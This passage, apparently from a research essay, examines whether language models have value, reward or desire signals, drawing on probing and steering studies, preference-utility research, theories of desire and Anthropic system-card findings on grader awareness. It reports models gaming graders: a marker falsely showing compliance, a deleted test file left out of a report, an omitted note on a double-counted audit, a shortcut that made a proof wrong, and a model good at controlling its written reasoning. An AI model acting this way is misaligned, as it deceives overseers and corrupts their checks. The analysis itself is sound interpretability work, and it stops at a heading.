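A prompt can closely reproduce the salt experiment. Suppose a model has played many rounds in which "left" leads to an apple and "right" to an orange, and each fruit earns 5 points. The prompt then adds "From now on, each apple loses you 5 points." The researcher measures the signal at the next mention of "left", before the model makes a choice or sees another result.

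| What the signal represents | "Left" before | "Left" after | "Right" after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored value, learned from past rounds | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Value worked out from the outcome | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Confidence that the fruit will appear | high | high | high |
| Importance | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The new sentence mentions apples but not "left", so the signal can change correctly only if the model combines the instruction with what it learned about the game. "Right" is a control, like the sugar lever. If the signal drops for both "left" and "right", it may just reflect the unpleasant tone of "cost".

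A signal that changes only for "left" can't be stored value, confidence or importance. It could still be value if it doesn't change, because a simple TD learner would fail this test too.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that come close to this. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and gave each task a utility, the score that best explained the choices. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity just after it had read the task. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

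Instructions alone changed the probe's scores. For example, scores for tasks about cheese rose when the prompt said "you adore cheese". Across many such instructions, the changes in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in what the models chose.

Gilg and colleagues also compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. The probe on Gemma normally scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but after a prompt to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 higher. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmful tasks lower after the prompt, though the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. The reversal therefore seems to depend on how Gemma processes the conversation, not just on which words appear in it.

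These results make it unlikely that the signal is a fixed label for topic or importance. However, they come from an easier test than the apple game, because the instruction names what the task is about. The model doesn't have to connect a neutral cue to a changed outcome, as the rats did with the lever. The tasks also earned no points, so the probe tracks what the model favors rather than an expected reward.

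Correctness may also contribute to the signal. Gilg and colleagues found that their probe scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, using only statements that both models could judge correctly. They take this as evidence that the probe detects a general preference, but it could equally be detecting some sense of being right. A task in which the model prefers a false answer would help distinguish the two.

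### Emotion-like signals that shift preferences

The probe's direction also affected Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activity on the text of one of two tasks and subtracted it on the text of the other. As they went from subtracting the direction on a task to adding it, the chance that Gemma picked that task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

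Emotion concepts can do something similar. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction for each one. To check that these directions respond to meaning, they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the activity changed with it.

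They then asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and used the choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" direction while the model read about that activity, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" direction.

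Steering with the "blissful" direction on half of the activities raised their preference scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, those shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the directions that correlated best with preference also tended to shift it most (r = 0.85).

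Both studies therefore found signals that are motivational in at least a minimal sense, but neither shows that its signal is an estimate of reward. Steering with "blissful" might make the model predict a better result from an activity, or it might strengthen the model's preference for the activity without changing that prediction.

An example from a newer Anthropic model shows how hard such signals are to interpret. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model trying to prove something unprovable. Activity along its "desperate" direction rose steadily as attempts failed, then fell sharply when the model settled on a shortcut that made the proof wrong. A signal that tracked lack of real progress should have stayed high. The drop might mean that the model expected the shortcut to pass, or only that it had stopped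 searching.

The direction that best reveals a signal may also differ from the one that best changes behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this for truthfulness and sentiment in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues' probe in Gemma generalized best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. So if steering with a value probe has little effect, the model may still use value along a somewhat different direction.

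A model's reports and preferences don't always match its behavior. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that models' reports of their own motivation are consistent with their behavior. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' utilities and their behavior.

Wanting differs most clearly from value when a person or model pursues something without expecting much from it. Zhang and colleagues describe people with addictions who crave a drug they know they won't enjoy. To look for this in a language model, a researcher could strengthen the signal for "left" and then, in separate runs, ask the model to pick an option and to say how many points it expects "left" to earn. The points should vary from round to round, so that the model has to estimate an average and can't copy a number from the prompt. If the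 signal represents value, strengthening it should raise both the expected points and the chance of picking "left". If it works like wanting, the model should pick "left" more often while its estimate of the points stays the same.

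## Whose reward or value does the signal describe?

A signal inside a language model can accurately estimate someone else's reward rather than the model's own. Models learn from text full of people who want things, and keeping track of what a kidnapper expects to get makes the next line of a ransom note easier to predict. A model could do this without having any stake in the outcome, just as a chess commentator can follow both players' chances without caring who wins.

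### Predicting an agent without sharing its goals

In the grid task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program and received no reward itself. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the program's own action values, with immediate rewards, and with the values a similar program would have learned from random rewards. The features matched the program's own values best, and zeroing the TD-like features made Llama's predictions worse. So a model can closely track another agent's values, and depend on that signal, even when the reward isn't its own.

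Llama's features also matched a temporal-difference (TD) error in the word network, which had no rewards for anyone, so finding such a match is weak evidence that the model values anything.

Llama made its own picks in the two-step game, but a program drew each one from Llama's probabilities for the next word. Llama may only have predicted what a sensible player would do, and its output would look the same if it were choosing for itself. The grid result doesn't show which is true, because a model could use the same mechanism to predict other agents and to make its own choices. To find out whose value a signal describes, a researcher has to give two agents different interests.

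### Two players with different results

Suppose Ana and Ben play a game in a set of prompts, and each can win or lose 5 points. The model chooses Ana's moves in some prompts, Ben's in others, and only keeps score in the rest.

| Ana's result | Ben's result | Signal for Ana's reward | Signal for Ben's reward | Signal for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | +5 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
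| +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

If one player always lost what the other won, their combined reward would always be zero, so a signal for it would look the same as no signal. The prompts therefore need some games in which both players win or both lose.

If the signal tracks results for the player the model is acting for, it should follow Ana's results when the model plays for Ana, Ben's when it plays for Ben, and neither's when it only keeps score. A signal that tracks whoever the current sentence is about would instead change with the player named, so the researcher should also vary which player the text mentions last.

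Gilg and colleagues found that their probe scored cheese tasks higher after the prompt "you adore cheese". A similar change could be made here, by writing "my brother adores cheese" instead and checking both the probe's scores and the model's choices. If the scores rise but the choices stay the same, the probe responds to anyone's liking for cheese, not just the model's.

### A described goal against the model's own task

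In Ana and Ben's game, the prompt tells the model whose side to take. Researchers can also test a signal on a task that the model performs as an assistant. Suppose a user asks a model to mark a student's proof, and the student makes a mistake in line four. The mistake worsens the student's prospects but not the model's, which may even improve because an obvious mistake makes the proof easier to mark.

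Xu and colleagues found that coordinate 1,517 dropped when a model made a mistake in its own solution. If it drops just as far at a mistake in the student's proof, it probably tracks whether the mathematics is correct. The researcher could also insert a comment into the model's feedback that wrongly marks a correct line as false. This makes the model's work worse but leaves the proof unchanged, so only a signal that tracks the model's own success should drop.

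A signal that belongs to the model should also affect its behavior in tasks unrelated to the one where researchers found it. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence of this for Gemma. When they trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the utilities they had fitted to Gemma's choices. Steering along the same direction increased Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way made Gemma refuse some harmless requests and, in one experiment, raise ethical concerns about 49% of harmless documents, none of which it had flagged before.

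These effects are broad enough to suggest that the signal doesn't only describe someone in the text. They might still come from a general representation of good and bad that the model applies to itself as well as to everything it reads. Steering can distinguish this from the model's own preference only if the two would lead to different choices.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that models have stable preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In most experiments, they presented each pair in both orders and ran each prompt ten times.

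They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The chance that the model picks $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of $d$. For example, with averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each, $d$ is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until they fit the recorded choices. If one set of numbers also predicts choices left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent.

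Larger models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random preferences would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

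An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to measuring value in the sense of expected future reward. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation was closer to what its likely endings implied. The fit was much worse when the stated probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work made a promotion less likely. This counts slightly against the claim that the models compute expected reward, since an agent that worked out value from the stated probabilities should handle unrealistic ones too.

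Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's average utility and variance from a model's activity as it processed the outcome. The probes worked better in larger models and in later layers, and in the largest models they predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. A probe could do this partly by detecting the topic, since outcomes about poverty differ in many ways from outcomes about kayaks. But topic doesn't explain everything, because in the study by Gilg and colleagues, the probe on a text-encoding model predicted utilities less accurately than the probes on Gemma and Qwen.

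These results don't show whose preferences were measured. In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to the choices it made as each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The method can therefore measure the preferences of a character the model is imitating. When the prompt assigns no role, it presumably measures the preferences of the model's default character, the helpful assistant.

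### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, relabeled the options and put the questions after long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions of the questions correlated strongly. But a correlation across many outcomes can remain high even if particular comparisons change a lot, including those behind the study's most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

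They calculated such exchange rates by fitting $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from group $X$. If two groups have the same $a$, the numbers of people with equal utility satisfy

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}.$$

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap in utility. If the rate is ten, the gap divided by $a$ is about 2.3, and halving the gap reduces the rate to about 3.2. A modest shift in utilities can therefore change the rate a lot without changing the ranking.

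The prompt has the model choose which state of the world it would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option die. A model might therefore treat the options as two pieces of news. Stating the deaths outright brings GPT-4o's exchange rates much closer to 1. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika says that time to reason has a similar effect.

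Forcing a choice can also create a preference where there was none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that their preference depended on the situation. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply for cases of indifference. A model without a preference often picks "A" whichever option comes first, so averaging over both orders gives each option 50%. They found that this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. But averaging doesn't fully deal with "it depends", because someone who gives that answer may have strong preferences once they know the details.

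*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' answers fit a single utility measured in dollars and found large inconsistencies. The results varied with the model and the form of the question. People are inconsistent too, and the paper recommends giving them the same test. Inconsistency makes it harder to treat one fitted number as *the* value of an outcome, though it doesn't by itself show that models lack preferences.

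A model's choices also depend on both its preferences and its beliefs. A model that recommends treating a patient may think the disease is likely, or it may think that missing the disease would be very bad. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, record a model's probabilities and its decisions, then infer the weights on each kind of error that best explain the decisions. If a model recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, for example, its decisions imply that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. That ratio could still reflect how the model expects a doctor to weigh the two errors, rather than the model's own preferences.

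### Preferences that don't motivate

A model might work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this in seven models. The researchers first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

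| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the comparison of high and low outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small. Larger gaps in utility didn't increase it, and neither did letting the models reason first on the essay task. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake.

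Readers of the researchers' summary, *Do LLMs have desires*, suggested that the models could tell the prizes were fake, or were already doing their best. The researchers answer the first point by noting that harmful prizes in the same kind of prompt did make the work worse. They answer the second by noting that entries written for a preferred outcome were no better than ordinary entries, and the models easily beat those when given the effort instruction.

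The researchers conclude that such preferences are not desires that motivate behavior. The result does count against the idea that a model tries harder for whatever it values. But a conscientious surgeon operates as carefully on a stranger as on a friend and still has preferences between them. Similarly, models trained to do good work for everyone might have preferences that affect which tasks they choose but not how well they do the tasks they're given. A study by Slama and colleagues, cited in the same paper, is consistent with this possibility. Models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

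### One signal for several characters

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a preference signal belongs to one character or to several. They trained their probe on Gemma's default assistant, then applied it while Gemma played other characters. When Gemma played the evil character, the probe's scores correlated with that character's utilities at +0.24. The evil character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15, so a probe that predicted only what the assistant would like should have produced a negative correlation. The positive correlation is weak, but its sign fits a signal that follows the active character.

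Steering with the assistant's direction worked for all six other characters, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. It could also make the evil character pick harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make Gemma follow the prompt that assigned the character.

These results suggest that Gemma partly reuses one signal for the preferences of whichever character it is playing. The researchers found no sign of a further set of preferences that all the characters share. The finding may not extend to characters that developers create by changing a model's weights. In a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, probes did not transfer between the sadist and the normal assistant in either direction.

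When a model acts as an assistant, its description of the assistant's next action is itself the action. For example, if the description includes a command that deletes a file, the file is deleted. So a signal that governs the active character's choices matters in practice in a way that a signal for a person in a story does not, even if the preferences belong to the character and the model only describes them.

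### When is a value signal a desire?

Even if a signal passed every ownership test, that would leave open whether the model wants anything, which depends on what a desire is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In Michael Smith's version, you want tea if you tend to do whatever you believe is likely to get you tea. Without the reference to belief, people who tend to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

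Fixed weights don't rule out this kind of desire. A sleeping person can want tea, and a model's weights likewise determine what it would do in situations it hasn't met. The theory does require flexibility. If a model takes another route to the same result when the usual one is blocked, that is better evidence of a desire than the same words repeated in the same situation.

The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected to defining desire as a disposition to act, because someone can have the disposition without the desire. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may end up serving that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. A language model might similarly become more likely to make an error because the prompt describes it. Some defenders of the definition reply that a desire must have the function of producing action. The player's belief doesn't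 have that function, but a signal in a model might if training preserved it because of its effect on the model's choices.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire starts from the brain's reward system, which contributes to action, pleasure and attention. We associate all three with desire, but Schroeder identifies desire with the learning that the system drives. On this theory, wanting tea means using representations of tea to drive reward-based learning, so that getting tea strengthens whatever led to it. Acting to get tea is a usual effect of the desire, not part of the desire itself.

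On this theory, a model whose weights no longer change is unlikely to have desires. Even during training, the grader's score usually drives the learning, and it comes from outside the model. PPO's value network comes closer to what the theory requires, but developers usually discard it before release. If anything has a desire in Schroeder's sense, it may be the whole training system, including the grader and the program that updates the weights.

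In-context reinforcement learning is a possible exception. If the TD-like feature in the two-step game makes Llama repeat choices that earned points, it plays roughly the role that Schroeder has in mind, though any resulting desire would last only as long as the prompt. If Llama instead rereads the record and works out which choice earns the most points, it isn't learning from reward in the relevant sense. Changing the feature when the outcome appears would help distinguish these cases.

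Many people will find Schroeder's theory hard to believe, because it allows a creature to have desires even if it can't move or feel. It also seems to imply that a drug that stopped someone from learning would stop them from wanting tea. A defender can answer that people knew water long before science discovered its chemical composition, and they may know desire in the same way, without knowing what it is. The defender can add that the drug blocks a learning system the person still has, so the desire can survive. A deployed model differs from the drugged person because the system that trained it was never part of it.

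*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) proposes a version of the reward theory that is easier to apply to a model with fixed weights. In the earlier theory of Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, you desire something if your reward system treats it as a reward when you get it. Pober argues that you desire it if your reward system predicts that it will be rewarding. A prediction doesn't require learning at the time, so a value signal in a deployed model looks more like a desire under Pober's theory. But the prediction has to come from the model's own reward system, so Llama's accurate estimates of the Q-learning program's rewards would not mean that Llama wants to reach the goal square.

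| Theory | Could a model with fixed weights have desires? | Evidence that would count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposition to act | Yes | It pursues the same result by different means |
| Reward-based learning | Only if learning within a prompt counts | Rewards in the prompt strengthen the choices that earned them |
| Prediction of reward | Yes, if it has a reward system of its own | A value signal that follows its own reward and not another agent's |

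Philosophers who accept a broadly functional view still disagree about language models. Course slides from Sorbonne Université describe a dispute between Patrick Butlin and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini over how rich a state's role must be to count as a real desire. Butlin worries that sampling from a statistical model of human language looks nothing like pursuing a goal.

Another question is who would have the desire. A paper that Butlin co-wrote, summarized on the philosophy site PhilPeople, considers three candidates: a running instance of a model, a persona combined with an instance, and a persona combined with a model. The choice matters for the dispositional theory because the same weights can produce an assistant that avoids harmful tasks and a villain that seeks them out. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't try to buy poison after the play. The comparable test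 for a language model with access to real tools is whether it keeps pursuing the goal after the user ends the role-play and gives it an unrelated task.

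## Do language models represent what their graders reward?

A model can keep track of what a character in a prompt wants without representing anything about its own training. The grader's score, by contrast, shaped the model's weights but never appeared in its input. A model could still learn about graders from pretraining text, which often discusses exams, benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Training could then strengthen what the model had learned. If an internal state that amounts to "someone will check the style of this code" leads the model to write code that scores well, each update makes that state more likely to recur in similar tasks.

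A language model could have the concept of a grader, a belief about what the grader rewards, or an estimate of the reward to come, and only the estimate would be a value signal. Similarly, a learner taking a driving test may know that the person beside her is an examiner without knowing what examiners look for. She may also know that examiners mark down drivers who forget to check their mirrors, and she may have a sense, as she drives, of whether she will pass.

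| What the model represents | It should change when | It should stay the same when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept of a grader | The task starts to look like something that someone will score | The scoring rules change |
| A belief about what the grader rewards | The scoring rules change | The answer gets better or worse |
| An estimate of the reward to come | The answer gets better or worse by those rules | The answer's wording changes but its score doesn't |

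Most of the evidence comes from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, and many of the findings in those cards depend on one new tool.

### Turning activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to describe a model's activity in ordinary English. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity at a single token and layer and writes a short description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training minimizes

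$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where $h$ is the activity, $z$ is the description, $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, so it comes to write descriptions that help the reconstructor.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text leading up to each token. After this first stage, the reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activity, and after full training they captured 60% to 80%.

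The descriptions often contain false statements. One description, produced while a model was reading about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that statements recurring across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. All these checks concern statements about the text a model was reading. Nobody can check the text to see whether a model was "worried" about a penalty, so the error rate for such statements is unknown.

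The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so its descriptions can include inferences that are not in the activity. If the activity shows that a model is editing a test file, the verbalizer might add that a grader will notice, simply because that text is likely to come next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this risk is lower than with a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives the activity at only one token.

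They also tested the method on a model whose beliefs about graders they knew. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. When this model added chocolate to a recipe, for example, the descriptions linked the choice to known biases of reward models. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the fictional study and could have mentioned the study even if the activity didn't contain it. Running this verbalizer on activity from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often that happens.

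An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence that the descriptions can capture a belief about reward. The user asked for an odd number, while a formula in the system prompt gave a reward of 0.2 for an even one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activity at a token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activity. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions at that token produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.

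The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so it probably changed what the model thought the formula rewarded. But the prompt stated this reward, so the result doesn't show that the model represents a reward it learned from a grader in training. The researchers also note that Opus's behavior on this prompt is brittle.

### Graders that the model never mentioned

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader but the model's own text did not. In one, the model broke a rule about how to do the task and left a marker in its work falsely indicating that it had complied. The verbalizer's descriptions of the marker included "possibly to cheat detection". In the other, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the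 file containing that test and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The descriptions just after the deletion included "grading will check this" and a worry about being penalized. About 10% of the tokens in this episode had descriptions about a grader.

Taken at face value, these descriptions show beliefs about what a grader checks and punishes, and the worry about a penalty comes close to an estimate of reward. But in the deletion episode, the model could read in its system prompt that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so it didn't have to infer that a grader existed. Anthropic didn't test whether the grader-related activity affected what the model did. The SAE features active as the model deleted the file were related to rule-breaking, but none were related to a grader. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders were too small to have learned the concept. That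 is plausible, but the verbalizer is still the only evidence that the model represented a grader in either episode.

In May 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how common such cases are in Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, had the verbalizer describe the activity at 50 random tokens from each, and had a Claude model judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, they found exploitative awareness, where the model seemed to be gaming the grader instead of pursuing the intended objective.

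The 5% could easily be too high or too low. If one flagged token is enough to count an episode, then a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of episodes even if the model never represented a grader at all. On the other hand, if grader-related activity occupies 1% of the tokens in an episode, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Anthropic thinks that the true rate may be above 5%, and doesn't trust the method to give precise figures.

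Fraser-Taliente and colleagues roughly estimated the false-alarm rate. They looked for a related concept, that the model is being tested, in 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. They flagged two (4%), and both mistakes were understandable because the conversations were about designing tests. With only 50 transcripts, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

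The Opus 4.8 result is therefore better evidence that the concept of a grader sometimes appears unprompted than it is of how often this happens. In the exploitative cases, the model would also need a belief about what the grader rewards, but that finding rests on one Claude model's judgment of what a second Claude model wrote about a third's activity.

### Where exploiting the grader pays

In June 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The researchers went further than in the earlier cards by asking which training tasks produce grader awareness and whether it affects behavior. They studied another version of the model and warn that the final one could give significantly different results.

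The researchers divided the coding tasks used in training into two groups, according to the risk that the model could get more reward by exploiting a language-model grader, and repeated the 50-token procedure. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk tasks. Most of it was nominal: the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in the high-risk tasks.

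We would expect this if training had strengthened awareness of the grader wherever that awareness helped increase reward. When a language model grades how a programmer behaves, presentation can affect the score, so it is useful to know what the grader scores highly. But the high-risk tasks also differ in their prompts and objectives, and the verbalizer might be responding to those differences rather than to awareness of the grader.

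To check the descriptions, the researchers built probes from pairs of prompts. They recorded the activity at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, such as one saying that the code is part of a training episode and will be graded on its style. The difference between the two gives a direction $d$. A token with activity $h$ then gets the score

$$\frac{(h-\bar h)\cdot d}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

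where $\bar h$ is the average activity over all the tokens collected. The score is 1 if the token's activity differs from the average in exactly the direction $d$, and 0 if it is unrelated to $d$.

Probe scores were higher in the high-risk tasks. Within those tasks, they were also higher in transcripts that the verbalizer had marked as grader-aware. This second comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on differences between the two groups of tasks. But the verbalizer and the probes read the same 50 tokens, so anything in the text that resembles talk of grading could both raise the probe scores and lead the verbalizer to mark the transcript. The researchers again failed to find the concept with SAE features.

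The probes mostly test for the concept of a grader, because every longer prompt mentions a training episode and the short one does not. Two of the prompts differ only in whether the code will be graded on "correctness" or on "style". Subtracting one from the other would cancel much of what they share and leave a direction for what the grader rewards. If that direction separated tasks graded on style from tasks graded by running tests, it would be evidence that the model has a belief about the grader's standards.

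Grader awareness also grew during training, mainly in the high-risk tasks, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. If the trend appeared only because the autoencoder worked better at some stages of training than others, it would be odd for it to show up mainly in the high-risk tasks. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning, looking for references to instructions that weren't in the task. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer overall than the verbalizer did. This agreement makes it likely that the growth was real, at least in the version the researchers studied.

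### Turning the grader down

The researchers then subtracted three grader-related directions from the model's activity at every layer while it worked on a sample of high-risk tasks. One direction came from a prompt stating only that the code would be graded, and the other two came from prompts about exploiting a language-model judge. As a control, they used a direction from two sentences, one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly dropped.

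The researchers counted three habits they believed the graders encouraged. The model often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior. The reward fell most with the most specific direction. The researchers saw little change in the content of the solutions, though they didn't measure this.

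These results connect grader-related activity to behavior that earns reward, which the evidence from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 doesn't do. The model may believe that graders like this behavior, but the same results could occur without that belief. A learner driver might exaggerate her mirror checks because she knows examiners look for them, or because she did so in every mock test and now does it automatically when an examiner is in the car. In both cases, persuading her that the examiner was a passenger would reduce the checks and lower her mark. Similarly, the model may have learned a presentation style that the concept of a grader triggers, without representing why that style earns reward.

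A lower reward also doesn't show that the model was estimating its reward, because removing any habit the grader likes would lower the score. Evidence for an estimate would have to come from behavior that depends on how well the model is doing, such as revising an answer only when its expected score is low.

Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff's ordinary use of the model, so features specific to the training tasks seem to trigger it. When Anthropic made some training prompts look more like ordinary use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. The model must therefore also respond to other differences between training and use.

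Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the model's grader awareness. It didn't try steering the model toward grader awareness, which it says would directly test whether that awareness encourages the model to exploit its tasks.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists the themes that came up most when a Claude-based investigator examined transcripts with the verbalizer. The first theme listed is that the model represents its task as something with a grader or hidden test to satisfy. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules charged for the same receipt. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the verbalizer produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted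 total and left out the note.

This comes closer to an estimate of reward than anything else in the cards, because it is about the penalty for one specific omission. But it is a single example. The investigator looked mainly at transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had instructed the investigator to look for mismatches between the model's activity and its words.

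Some of Opus 5's written reasoning shows that a model can represent how to earn a higher score without acting on it. In a separate review of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, a grader picked out 18 for closer attention. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score more points but decided not to use it, for instance because it would be "gaming" the test.

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on grader awareness that the model expresses in its text. Anthropic also ranks Mythos 5.1 there among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. It takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, evidence from internal activity matters more, because a model could keep its thoughts about a grader out of the text.

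Anthropic's results for these models aren't comparable, because it sampled broadly across training for Opus 4.8, studied only coding tasks for Mythos 5, and used mostly flagged transcripts for Opus 5. The change from "rare" in Mythos Preview to the top theme in Opus 5 therefore doesn't establish a trend. The best evidence of growth is still the comparison of successive versions during Mythos 5's training.

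### Signals that accompany reward hacking

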